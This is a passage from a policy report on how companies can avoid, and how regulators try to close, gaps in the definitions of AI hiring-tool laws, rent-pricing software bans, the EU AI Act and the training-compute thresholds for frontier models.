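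The researchers would extend the law to any system that produces a simplified score or ranking from job seekers' data, however the employer uses it. An employer could then avoid the law only by giving up the ranking, which would be a real loss with 400 applications to read. But an employer that hardly looks at the scores would also need an audit. The researchers acknowledge that the current law may give employers a reason to rely less on algorithms, and a broader definition would remove that reason.

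### The comptroller's audit

In a December 2025 report, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings. The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 complaint line, and 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

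We can't tell from these numbers how many employers are avoiding the law. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits. All of them had acted as though the law might apply. The review found mistakes among companies that were trying to comply, or at least appearing to, and did not test any employer that had decided it was exempt.

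The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it relied mainly on complaints, and applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they haven't been told about. It agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including making more use of interviews and tool demonstrations. It declined to research why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

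In the example of the 400 applicants, an investigator could test the model's influence by removing its scores from the company's records and seeing how many of the 20 people on the shortlist remained. If most of them dropped off, the company would find it hard to claim that the recruiter mattered as much as the model. However, the rule concerns the weight given to the output, and the company would argue that it had given the recruiter's mark the same weight.

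A newer city law, the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026), may produce better information because it orders a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees.

### Whether a reviewer corrects a biased model

The best recent experiment suggests that recruiters don't reliably catch a model's mistakes, so employers could do significant harm by using the human-involvement exit. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose among job candidates for 16 occupations. They controlled the quality of the résumés and used names and affiliations to signal race. Some participants saw recommendations from a simulated AI system, and the researchers varied how strongly it favored one racial group.

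People who worked without AI, or with an unbiased system, chose candidates from every group at equal rates. When the system favored a group, participants favored it too, up to 90% of the time. The recommendations sometimes swayed even participants who considered them poor or unimportant. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made people 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit common stereotypes about race and status, so preparation may help somewhat.

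The participants were not making real hires, and a professional recruiter with her reputation at stake might be more careful. Recruiters working alone can also be biased. But the participants had real discretion, since they could ignore the AI system whenever they liked, and they still reproduced much of its bias. A recruiter with 400 applications to review would presumably do no better.

Yew and colleagues see the same problem in European law. They use the term "human veneers" for people added to a process so that an AI system falls outside the EU AI Act's definition.

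The experiment also suggests that a recruiter who records her own judgment before seeing the score is likely to contribute more than one who sees the score first, since participants who never saw a biased recommendation were not influenced by one. Colorado's attorney general has proposed a rule that takes this order into account.

### Colorado's retreat from "substantial factor"

Colorado passed a much broader AI law in 2024. It applied to systems that made, or were a "substantial factor" in making, important decisions about people's jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. To count as a substantial factor, a system's output only had to assist in the decision and be capable of altering the result, so a score with half the weight would easily have qualified.

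The law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports. The new law applies from January 1, 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the legislature dropped the duty to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and the requirements for risk-management programs and annual impact assessments. The sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News the earlier law was "pretty aggressive".

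The duties shrank much more than the scope. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that "materially influences" a decision. The output must be a more than trivial ("non-de minimis") factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. An employer must tell applicants that it uses such a tool. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, the employer must describe the tool's role and explain how to request more information. The applicant can then ask the employer to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable.

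For that reconsideration, the law requires a reviewer who has the authority to change the decision, is trained for the task, looks at the underlying evidence and does "not default to the system output". Colorado makes genuine human review one of the duties, while an employer in New York City can use nominal human involvement to avoid its duties.

Much depends on how the state interprets "de minimis". In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asked for comments on two standards. Under the first, a factor is de minimis only if its impact is trifling, trivial or incidental, and an output doesn't become de minimis just because other factors mattered more. Under the second, a factor is de minimis if it isn't a "substantial factor", and it may qualify as de minimis if independent factors played "a significantly larger role". The second standard takes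 the term "substantial factor" from the 2024 law but makes the test harder to meet.

Both standards would presume that a score influenced a decision if the score concerned the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it or used it to screen information, and the decision matched it. They differ in how an employer could rebut the presumption. Under the first, the employer could show that the recruiter recorded an independent judgment before seeing the score, never viewed the score, or decided against it. Under the second, the employer could show that a qualified recruiter with authority to decide had analyzed substantial other information that supported the same result. Almost any recruiter who reads résumés could fit that description, including one who read them after seeing the score and agreed with it.

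The company in the example might respond to the second standard by raising the recruiter's weight to 75%. With the same spread of marks, the model would still account for about 92% of the variation in the result. Whether the recruiter then played a significantly larger role depends on whether the state means the assigned weight or the actual effect on the result, which the proposal doesn't specify.

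A company could also try to avoid the law by replacing its scoring model with a language model that writes a paragraph about each applicant, then arguing that the paragraph isn't a simplified output. Colorado's law exempts tools used solely to summarize or organize information for human review. The proposal addresses this tactic by extending its presumption to any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion". A summary that lists an applicant's past jobs would probably be exempt, while one that calls her career "unfocused" probably wouldn't.

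The department published an interim draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the department to narrow the presumption. EPIC, a privacy group, joined two consumer groups in asking for stronger rules. The presumption partly solves the problem that defeated researchers in New York. Once the attorney general shows that an employer's recruiters saw the scores and followed them, the employer has to produce the evidence about how the recruiters decided. But only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the employer still initially decides whether to notify anyone.

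### California's two definitions

California has two sets of rules that take opposite approaches. The state's privacy regulator first proposed to cover technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, which would have included a score used as a key factor. Its narrower final rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output without human involvement. Human involvement counts only if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

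Employers must do more to avoid these rules than to avoid New York City's. If a recruiter marks everyone at about 70 without reading the applications, she hasn't analyzed anything, so the rules would probably still cover her employer. An employer could avoid them by having her review the applications properly, but the experiment by Wilson and colleagues suggests that even attentive people absorb a model's bias. The rules' duties for automated decisions start on January 1, 2027, the same day as Colorado's law. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes the two states' thresholds as "vastly different".

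California's civil-rights regulator chose a broader definition. Its employment rules, in force since October 2025, cover a computational process that makes a decision or facilitates a human one, so adding a recruiter doesn't exempt a tool. This breadth is workable because the rules mainly apply California's existing ban on job discrimination to these tools, and an employer with a fair tool has little extra to do apart from keeping records.

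Workday, a large seller of hiring software, has reportedly favored a test that would cover a tool only if it were the "controlling" factor in a decision. This would suit a vendor whose customers keep a person at the end of the process, because those customers could nearly always say that the person was in control.

| Rule | Role the tool must play | Does it cover the employer that averages the score with a recruiter's mark? |
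|---|---|---|
| New York City | used alone, outweighs every other criterion, or overrules them | no |
| Colorado, 2024 law (repealed) | assists and could alter the outcome | yes |
| Colorado, first proposed standard | more than trivial, and affects the outcome | yes |
| Colorado, second proposed standard | a substantial factor | probably, but perhaps not if the recruiter's mark has more weight |
| California privacy rules | replaces human decision-making | only if the recruiter's review is nominal |
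| California civil-rights rules | makes or facilitates the decision | yes |
| "Controlling" factor test | controls the decision | probably not |

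## Rent-setting software and the ban on non-public data

An employer can avoid New York City's hiring law by changing how its recruiters use a model's output. The first laws on rent-setting software restricted the model's inputs instead, by banning software that calculated rents from competitors' non-public data. RealPage, the largest vendor, stopped using that data in its recommendations and kept selling the software.

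RealPage's revenue management software recommends apartment rents based on how many apartments in a building are empty, how fast people are signing leases and what other buildings charge. According to Wilson Sonsini's *DOJ Settles Its Algorithmic Price Fixing Case Against RealPage*, the Justice Department alleged that landlords who used the software gave RealPage their non-public rents and lease terms, and that the software used this data to advise those landlords and their competitors.

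Two landlords would break antitrust law if they met to exchange this information and agree on rents. The Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 on the theory that landlords had done much the same through a shared vendor. Its amended complaint, reprinted in the Federal Register (2025), alleges that landlords agreed with RealPage to share data and use the software to align their prices. According to Reed Smith's *Algorithmic pricing under pressure*, the department also alleged that some features restrained price cuts and that RealPage hosted meetings where competitors shared sensitive information.

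RealPage denies helping anyone fix prices. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), the company's lawyers wrote that no customer sees another's data and that customers often set rents that differ from the software's recommendation.

### San Francisco's definition and RealPage's redesign

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors passed the first local ban on September 3, 2024, and it took effect on October 14. The city's *Use and Sale of Algorithmic Devices Prohibited* defines an "algorithmic device" as one that uses algorithms "to perform calculations of non-public competitor data" on local or statewide rents or occupancy, in order to advise a landlord on rents or on leaving units vacant. Each month of use in each apartment counts as a separate violation, so a landlord who used a banned product for a year in a 200-unit building would commit 2,400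 violations.

Philadelphia followed in October with a ban on software that recommends rents and collects non-public data on prices, supply and occupancy. Ballard Spahr (2025) also lists Berkeley, Minneapolis, San Diego and Seattle among the cities that passed bans.

This test requires both non-public data and advice. A vendor that stopped giving advice would have nothing to sell, so dropping the data was much easier. The day after San Francisco's vote, RealPage announced that it was removing non-public competitor data from its recommendations in the city and that customers anywhere could choose to do the same. It had no plans to withdraw any product, and said its software "provides value to its customers in all of its configurations". By December 2025, its lawyers had told a court that current versions used no non-public competitor data to generate recommendations anywhere.

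RealPage presented the change as compliance, which it was if the city objected to the data. But competing landlords could still take advice from the same adviser, which may have been the city's objection.

It is also unclear whether the redesign takes the software fully outside San Francisco's definition. A vendor can train a model on competitors' private data and later run it on public data alone. The model then makes no new calculations with the private data, but its recommendations still depend on that data. A tenant's suit filed in summer 2026, *Gomez v. Greystar*, could lead a court to decide this question. The tenant alleges that Greystar, a large apartment manager, broke the ordinance by using products from RealPage and a competitor, Yardi, according to Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026).

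### How a shared algorithm can align public prices

Suppose two similar buildings, A and B, have 100 apartments each and charge $2,000 a month. Each has five vacancies. A manager who cuts the rent to $1,950 fills some of them, partly by attracting tenants who would have chosen the other building. A's monthly income depends on what both do:

| | B charges $2,000 | B charges $1,950 |
|---|---|---|
| A charges $2,000 | $190,000 (95 let) | $184,000 (92 let) |
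| A charges $1,950 | $193,050 (99 let) | $187,200 (96 let) |

Each building earns more by cutting its rent, whatever the other does. If the managers decide separately, both cut, tenants pay $50 less and each building earns $187,200. If one vendor advises both, it can design its software to keep each rent at $2,000 unless the other building cuts first. Each building then earns $190,000. The software needs no private data from the other building to do this, because both rents are advertised online.

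This result can occur even if the vendor does not intend it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues had simple learning programs set prices against each other in simulated markets. The programs received only past prices and no instructions to cooperate, but they regularly learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish a rival that undercut them.

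Assad and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in German gas stations, whose prices are public in real time. Stations that appeared to adopt pricing software raised their margins only if they had local competitors. Where there were just two stations, margins rose only if both adopted it. The researchers inferred adoption from changes in pricing behavior, and gasoline prices change far more often than rents. The result therefore shows that the mechanism is possible with public data, but not how strong it is for apartments.

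Private data probably makes coordination easier. Landlords often compete by offering discounts that don't appear in the advertised rent. An apartment advertised at $2,500 a month, with one month free on a one-year lease, costs about $2,292 a month. Software with access to leases can detect that discount and respond to it, while software that uses only advertisements may miss it. Economists have long regarded secret discounts as a threat to cartels, because members can't punish a price cut they don't see. Non-public data is therefore more than a proxy for the harm, and removing it may have reduced the harm somewhat.

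RealPage draws the opposite conclusion from the same discounts, arguing that a ban on non-public data won't necessarily benefit renters because actual rents are on average lower than advertised ones. Software that treats the $2,500 listing as the actual rent might recommend too high a rent, but a vendor could correct for this by estimating the usual discount.

The case for the software is that better forecasts help a landlord compete. A manager who learns early that demand is falling can cut the rent before apartments stand empty for months. RealPage's brief cites *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision about hotel pricing software, for the view that setting prices to maximize profits "is how one competes". This is true of a hotel or landlord acting alone. In the example, A would also maximize its profits by holding its rent at $2,000, but only because it could rely on B's software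 to do the same.

How often it could rely on that depends on how many nearby buildings use the same software. According to Multifamily Dive, RealPage says under 7% of US rental units use its two main pricing products, while the District of Columbia attorney general claims that 90% of units in the city's buildings with 50 or more apartments use RealPage software. Both could be correct. The national figure includes rented houses and small buildings, but someone looking for an apartment in a large Washington building mostly compares it with similar buildings.

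### What the software did to rents

The most detailed estimate comes from Calder-Wang and Kim's *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024). They matched data on which property managers had adopted pricing software to rents and occupancy in US apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019. Rents in buildings with the software rose more in booms and fell more in busts than rents in other buildings in the same market, which is consistent with the forecasting argument. But rents were also higher overall where more landlords used the software.

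To separate the two explanations, the researchers estimated how renters respond to prices and tested which kind of landlord behavior best fit the data. Landlords who used the same software looked more like a group maximizing joint profits than independent competitors. The implied markup was about $25 a month per apartment, across about 4.2 million apartments.

In *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing*, the White House Council of Economic Advisers (2024) estimated a higher cost of $70 a month for the average apartment priced by an algorithm, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023. These figures imply about 4.5 million apartments, close to the number in the other study, so the two estimates differ mainly in the effect per apartment. The council's model assumes that landlords who use the software set prices jointly, so the figure estimates what coordination would cost if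 it happened and is not separate evidence that it did.

Other numbers from the litigation are harder to interpret. Prosecutors said one landlord raised rents by more than 25% within 11 months of adopting the software, according to ProPublica, whose 2022 investigation prompted the first tenant suits. But rents may have been rising at other buildings too. In October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Companies settle partly to avoid the risk and expense of a trial, so the sum doesn't measure the overcharge.

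Both estimates concern the software before the redesign. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of rents before and after RealPage removed the non-public data. San Francisco is a poor natural experiment because RealPage offered the same change everywhere else at the same time and said its products served only 10% of the city's rental units. A researcher would need to know which buildings switched and when, and RealPage has that information.

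### The federal settlement

The Justice Department's proposed settlement with RealPage, filed in November 2025, also focuses on non-public data, but it distinguishes two uses. RealPage may not use competitors' non-public data, with limited exceptions, when a landlord is using the software to get recommendations, which the Justice Department (2025) calls runtime operation. It may train its models on such data if the data is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from a lease still in effect, so it could not use data from a two-year lease signed 18 months ago.

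The age limit makes the data less useful for tracking what a competitor charges now. It does less to stop RealPage from learning how renters behave. If last year's leases show how many tenants leave when rent rises by $50, that figure is probably still roughly right this year, and RealPage can use it in a model that advises competing landlords.

Some other terms address coordination more directly. According to REBusinessOnline's *Justice Department, RealPage Settle Lawsuit Over Use of Revenue Management Software*, RealPage must remove or redesign features that limited price decreases or aligned competing users' prices. It must also stop surveying landlords for sensitive information, and its models must not identify geographic effects narrower than a state. A court-appointed monitor would check compliance, which matters because an outsider can't see what data a recommendation used.

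Bisnow's *RealPage Strikes Landmark Deal With Federal Government To Settle Antitrust Claims* reports that RealPage told clients the settlement would mean "limited product adjustments", most of them in line with existing practice. RealPage had reason to reassure its customers, but the statement fits the earlier evidence that it could give up the non-public data with little loss. Several states are still pursuing their own antitrust claims. In September 2026 they asked a federal court to reject RealPage's argument that the settlement had made those claims moot, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

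### New York drops the data condition

New York's 2025 law applies whether or not the data is public. It covers software that performs a "coordinating function", which the New York State Senate's *Agreements to not compete with respect to residential rental dwelling units* defines as doing all three of these things: collecting prices, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, analyzing them by computer, and recommending rents or other lease terms. Training an algorithm on the information counts as analyzing it, so the law also covers the year-old training data that the federal settlement allows. It exempts products used to set rents under rent stabilization and affordable housing programs.

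The law bars landlords from setting rents on such software's recommendations "knowingly or with reckless disregard", and vendors from using it to facilitate an agreement among landlords not to compete. According to RealPage's brief, the maximum penalties are a fine of $1 million per violation for a company and four years in prison for an individual.

The definition still applies only if every condition is met, and the easiest condition to avoid may now be the recommendation. Suppose a vendor's screen shows how many applicants to expect at each possible rent, and the income that would follow. An employee picks the rent with the highest income. The vendor hasn't literally recommended anything, but the employee has as much guidance as before. A court might well treat the chart as a recommendation, and few landlords would risk a felony charge to test this. A vendor could more safely use only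 the landlord's own data, but it would lose the comparison with other buildings, and with it most of the means of coordinating rents.

RealPage told its New York customers that the law prohibited the sale and use of its software, and it sued in November 2025. It did not announce a redesign this time.

### California's common pricing algorithms

California's AB 325, in force since January 1, 2026, applies beyond housing. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method, used by two or more people, that uses competitor data to recommend, set or otherwise influence a price. The data can be public. A chart that influences a landlord's rent without recommending one would probably meet the definition.

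But the statute only forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing someone to adopt the price it recommends. A vendor can therefore keep its data and its recommendations if customers remain free to ignore them and nobody can prove an agreement. RealPage already describes its recommendations as optional. A vendor loses little by leaving the choice to landlords if most of them follow the advice anyway.

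AB 325 makes this workaround somewhat less secure by reducing what a plaintiff has to allege at the start of an antitrust case. The complaint must make an agreement plausible, but it need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action. More plaintiffs can therefore get access to a company's internal documents, although they still have to prove the agreement at trial.

### The free-speech challenge in New York

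RealPage argues that its recommendations are speech and that New York has banned advice. Its main example of the law's breadth depends on the fact that the law covers public data. According to RealPage's brief, a sponsor conceded in the Assembly that a small landlord who asks ChatGPT to analyze rents on the internet "may fit the profile of price fixing". The state replies that it is regulating anticompetitive conduct. MLex's *New York AG files reply supporting dismissal of RealPage's challenge* (2026) summarizes the state's argument that landlords who use the recommendations form a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which competitors coordinate through a company they all deal with.

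On September 29, 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked the provision on landlords. Devlin (2026) reports in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* that Caproni treated the recommendations as commercial speech and found that the provision probably failed intermediate scrutiny, the level of review that Florida's social media law survived. Caproni called the decision a "close call".

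Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* reports that the attorney general asked Caproni to reconsider and that RealPage opposed the request. Caproni does not appear to have ruled on it yet. Her order covers only part of the law, so a vendor that licenses the software in New York may still face a case for facilitating an agreement among its customers.

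## The EU AI Act's definitions and the training-compute thresholds

US lawmakers have written separate definitions for chatbots, social feeds, hiring tools and rent-setting software. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, instead uses a single definition of an "AI system" and assigns duties mainly according to what the system is for. It imposes no duties on most systems. "High-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, must meet requirements on accuracy, risk management and human oversight. A separate chapter regulates general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT, and adds duties for the most capable ones. It identifies these largely by whether the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, called training compute, exceeds a threshold.

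### The seven elements

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), first released in February 2025, divide the definition in Article 3(1) into seven elements:

| Element | How the Commission reads it |
|---|---|
| machine-based | runs on hardware and software of any kind, including quantum computers |
| designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy" | can produce an output that no person controls or specifies exactly |
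| "may exhibit adaptiveness" after deployment | optional: the system may go on learning in use but doesn't have to |
| has explicit or implicit objectives | has goals that a developer coded or that its behavior reveals |
| infers from its input how to generate outputs | learns from data, or reasons from knowledge that experts encoded |
| outputs "such as" predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | produces something in one of these four broad categories |
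| outputs can influence physical or virtual environments | affects its surroundings, from a robot arm to a flow of data |

Of these seven elements, only autonomy and inference give a designer much room to avoid the definition. Nearly all useful software runs on machines, has an objective, produces an output and affects something, and the definition doesn't require adaptiveness.

The Commission sets a low bar for autonomy. A system is autonomous enough if it works out the answer itself, even when a person types in the data. The autonomy requirement excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand.

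Inference is harder to pin down. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, excludes "simpler traditional software systems" and systems that follow rules "defined solely by natural persons". The Commission gives four groups of examples:

- software that speeds up established optimization methods, such as a model that approximates cloud physics inside a weather simulation
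- basic data processing, such as a spreadsheet or a sales dashboard that makes no recommendations
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by fixed rules
- simple prediction, such as using last week's average temperature to forecast tomorrow's.

These exclusions depend on how sophisticated the software is, regardless of its use. Suppose an employer uses a tool that predicts how long each applicant will stay by averaging how long past employees from the same postcode stayed. The tool only calculates averages, so it is probably a simple prediction system outside the Act, but it could still lead the employer to reject most applicants from a poor neighborhood.

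A lender might replace a neural network with logistic regression, a decades-old formula for estimating the odds of a yes-or-no outcome such as default. The guidelines name logistic regression among well-established methods, though in a passage about optimization, and treat long use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing. If a court agreed that the lender's new system fell outside the definition, the lender would lose only whatever accuracy the neural network had added. But the switch might not work, because the guidelines also describe learning from labeled examples as an AI technique, and logistic regression learns that way. The guidelines also aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

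### Three tiers of avoidance

Yew and colleagues sort the ways of avoiding the Act into three tiers: its scope, its exemptions and its categories.

A company in the first tier argues that the Act doesn't apply to it. It can dispute that its product is an AI system, or keep the system outside the EU while still earning money there. In the second tier, the company admits that it has an AI system but claims an exemption. The Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. Yew and colleagues compare this to the research exemption in international whaling rules, under which Japan killed about 330 whales a year. The Act also has exemptions for open-source AI, but it doesn't define a free and open-source license. A company could publish a model that is too expensive for almost anyone else to run and still claim the exemption.

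In the third tier, the company accepts that the Act applies but aims for a less strictly regulated category. Education is a high-risk area, so a company might sell a tutoring system as a general-purpose model that can also be used in schools. A business that adapts someone else's high-risk system might use written prompts instead of further training, so it can deny making a "substantial modification" and leave the provider's duties with the original developer.

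These are all predictions. Yew and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that there was "little documentation" of such behavior under the Act. The period since then has been a poor test of the predictions, because the duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027 and companies have little reason to redesign products to avoid them before then.

The Commission's draft guidelines partly address the tutoring example. According to the law firm Freshfields, a system presented as broadly applicable may count as intended for high-risk uses unless the provider clearly and consistently excludes them. The provider could put that exclusion in its terms and marketing. A school that used the product to grade exams anyway could then become responsible for the provider's duties, although it would know much less than the provider about how the model works.

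### Adding a person or a layer of rules

Suppose a lender's model advises a loan officer, who is free to ignore it. Yew and colleagues think the lender could argue that the system relies partly on a human and can't act alone, so it is neither fully machine-based nor autonomous. But the loan officer might well follow the model's mistakes, as participants did in the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues.

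The guidelines on the definition leave little room for this argument. They treat a recommendation as an output in its own right, and one example is a recruitment system that suggests candidates for people to evaluate. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May, add that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a system intended for a high-risk use. The New York employer that averaged a model's score with a recruiter's mark would not avoid the high-risk classification in Europe by doing so. The Act makes human oversight one of the duties for high-risk systems, as Colorado's new law does.

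In Yew and colleagues' other example, a company wraps its model in ordinary software. The lender's neural network might read bank statements and give each applicant labels such as "irregular income", which 30 rules written by staff then turn into a decision. The lender could then describe its product as a rule-based system. Yew and colleagues call this "reverse AI washing", because companies usually exaggerate how much AI their products contain. In another version, the network labels everyone in advance and the product only searches the stored results.

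Neither version looks likely to escape the definition. The draft guidelines say that "split architectures are assessed as a whole", expressly to stop designers from circumventing the rules. That passage concerns several AI systems working together, and the lender could object that its 30 rules aren't an AI system. But the network is one, and its labels largely decide who gets a loan. Storing the labels doesn't help much, because the definition covers both building and using a system, and an element present in only one phase can still count.

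The lender would have a better chance of avoiding the Act's definition if it removed the network. It could train a model, study which applicants it rejects, and have an employee write 30 rules that produce nearly the same results. The finished product would contain no machine learning. Whether people alone had defined the rules would depend on how the employee arrived at them, and an outsider could hardly check that.

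Recital 22 says the Act should cover providers and deployers outside the EU if they intend their system's output to be used inside it, to prevent circumvention. The lender would therefore still be covered if it moved its servers to Singapore. Yew and colleagues suggest that a company could instead have an analyst in Singapore read the output and send only her own decision to Europe. The company would argue that the EU received a human judgment and no AI output. This argument seems weak if the company ran the model to decide on European loans, but no court has ruled on it. Recital 22 does not address products redesigned within the EU.

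### Self-assessment under Article 6(3)

The Act also gives providers a lawful way out of the high-risk category. As the European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out, a system built for a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes systems that don't materially influence a decision. A system qualifies if it meets any one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
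- it improves the result of something a person has already finished
- it detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, and doesn't replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review
- it performs a task preparatory to an assessment.

This carve-out joins its conditions with "or", so the provider needs to meet only the easiest one. The provider also makes the assessment itself, before anyone else has looked at the product.

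The draft guidelines interpret the conditions narrowly. They treat sorting school applications by the grade applied for as a procedural task, but not labeling documents "useful" or "less useful" to an official. Finding the relevant legal provisions may count as preparatory, but recommending an outcome does not.

Some products will be hard to classify. Suppose a language model condenses a 200-page asylum file to two pages for a caseworker. It doesn't rank or recommend anything, so the vendor will call it preparatory. But if the summary omits a medical report of torture, that omission may decide the case. The guidelines deny the procedural exemption to tools that "filter out or hide documents", which could include summarizers, since every summary leaves something out.

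Because of the exception for profiling, many of the most sensitive products can't avoid high-risk status this way. A system for a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as her reliability, health or performance at work. Programs that score résumés or borrowers do this by design. The exception can also apply to products whose makers weren't thinking about profiling. In one of the Commission's examples, a company uses a system to check its hiring for departures from past decisions. This might qualify under the third condition, but the system also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it is high-risk. A customs system that rates the risk of shipments doesn't profile anyone, because it assesses goods.

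A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must write down its assessment, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to national authorities if they ask. According to the European Commission's *Article 80* page, if an authority disagrees with the assessment, the provider gets a period in which to comply and faces a fine if it doesn't. If the authority establishes that the provider misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the requirements, the provider can be fined for the misclassification itself.

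The penalty for deliberate misclassification is an anti-avoidance rule, and the possible fines are large compared with the cost of complying. Yew and colleagues cite estimates of up to €400,000 for bringing some systems into compliance, while the maximum fine is at least €15 million. Even a 3% chance of the maximum fine would make the expected penalty higher than the cost of compliance. But authorities rarely impose the maximum, and they would have to prove why the provider chose the classification. The main evidence is likely to be the provider's written assessment, which a careful provider will write with that in mind.

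The Commission may add or modify one of the four conditions if there is concrete evidence that harmless systems are being classified as high-risk, and must delete one if there is concrete evidence that this is necessary to maintain protection. The list of high-risk uses stays fixed unless the Commission amends it, which it must consider doing once a year.

### What the digital omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the "digital omnibus", *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The Commission had proposed abolishing registration for systems that providers exempt under Article 6(3). The final text keeps registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but shortens the entry. Providers no longer have to summarize why they consider the system not high-risk or list the countries where they sell it, but they must still state which of the four conditions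 they rely on. A journalist searching the database can therefore learn that a vendor regards its asylum software as preparatory, but must look elsewhere for the reasoning.

The omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as elevators and medical devices. The delay gives companies more time to use a transitional rule to avoid these duties. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A company could therefore avoid the requirements by launching a hiring tool in November 2027 and leaving it unchanged. This would put most software at a considerable disadvantage, since competitors would keep improving their products, but the disadvantage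 would be smaller for a simple scoring model that already does its job. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

Another amendment changes the meaning of "safety component", which determines whether AI inside a regulated product is high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but the definition also covers any component whose failure endangers health and safety, whatever its purpose. Because of this second test, a manufacturer can't avoid the definition by saying that software controlling an elevator's doors is there for efficiency, as it could under the first test alone.

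### Thresholds for training compute

For general-purpose models the Act uses a number. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses "systemic risk", if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The provider then has to notify the Commission and take on further duties concerning documentation, cybersecurity and oversight. Engineers usually estimate the total for a language model with a rule of thumb:

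operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the 10²⁵ threshold. Training the same model on 17 trillion tokens would put it just over the threshold.

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law signed in September 2025, sets its training-compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Any developer that trains a model above the threshold must meet some requirements, such as reporting critical safety incidents. Stricter requirements, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply only if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

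The heavier duties apply only to developers that meet every condition, and some fall short on revenue without trying to avoid those duties. A research company with $5 billion from investors and nothing yet to sell could train the largest model in the world and owe only the lighter duties. An established company can't get the same result by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary, because its affiliates' revenue counts.

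New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill also set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but it added conditions based on compute spending. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after lawmakers agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53, including the $500 million revenue condition.

Legislators chose training compute as a proxy for capability because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and because a developer can estimate the figure before training begins. Yew and colleagues note that critics regard the EU's threshold as a haphazard proxy for risk.

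### How capable models end up below the line

One method is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Suppose the large "teacher" has 500 billion parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The "student" has 50 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 4.5 × 10²⁴. Under a recital in the Act, the computation used to generate synthetic training data also counts. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating 1 trillion of the student's tokens with the teacher adds 10²⁴. The student's total is 5.5 × 10²⁴, about half the limit.

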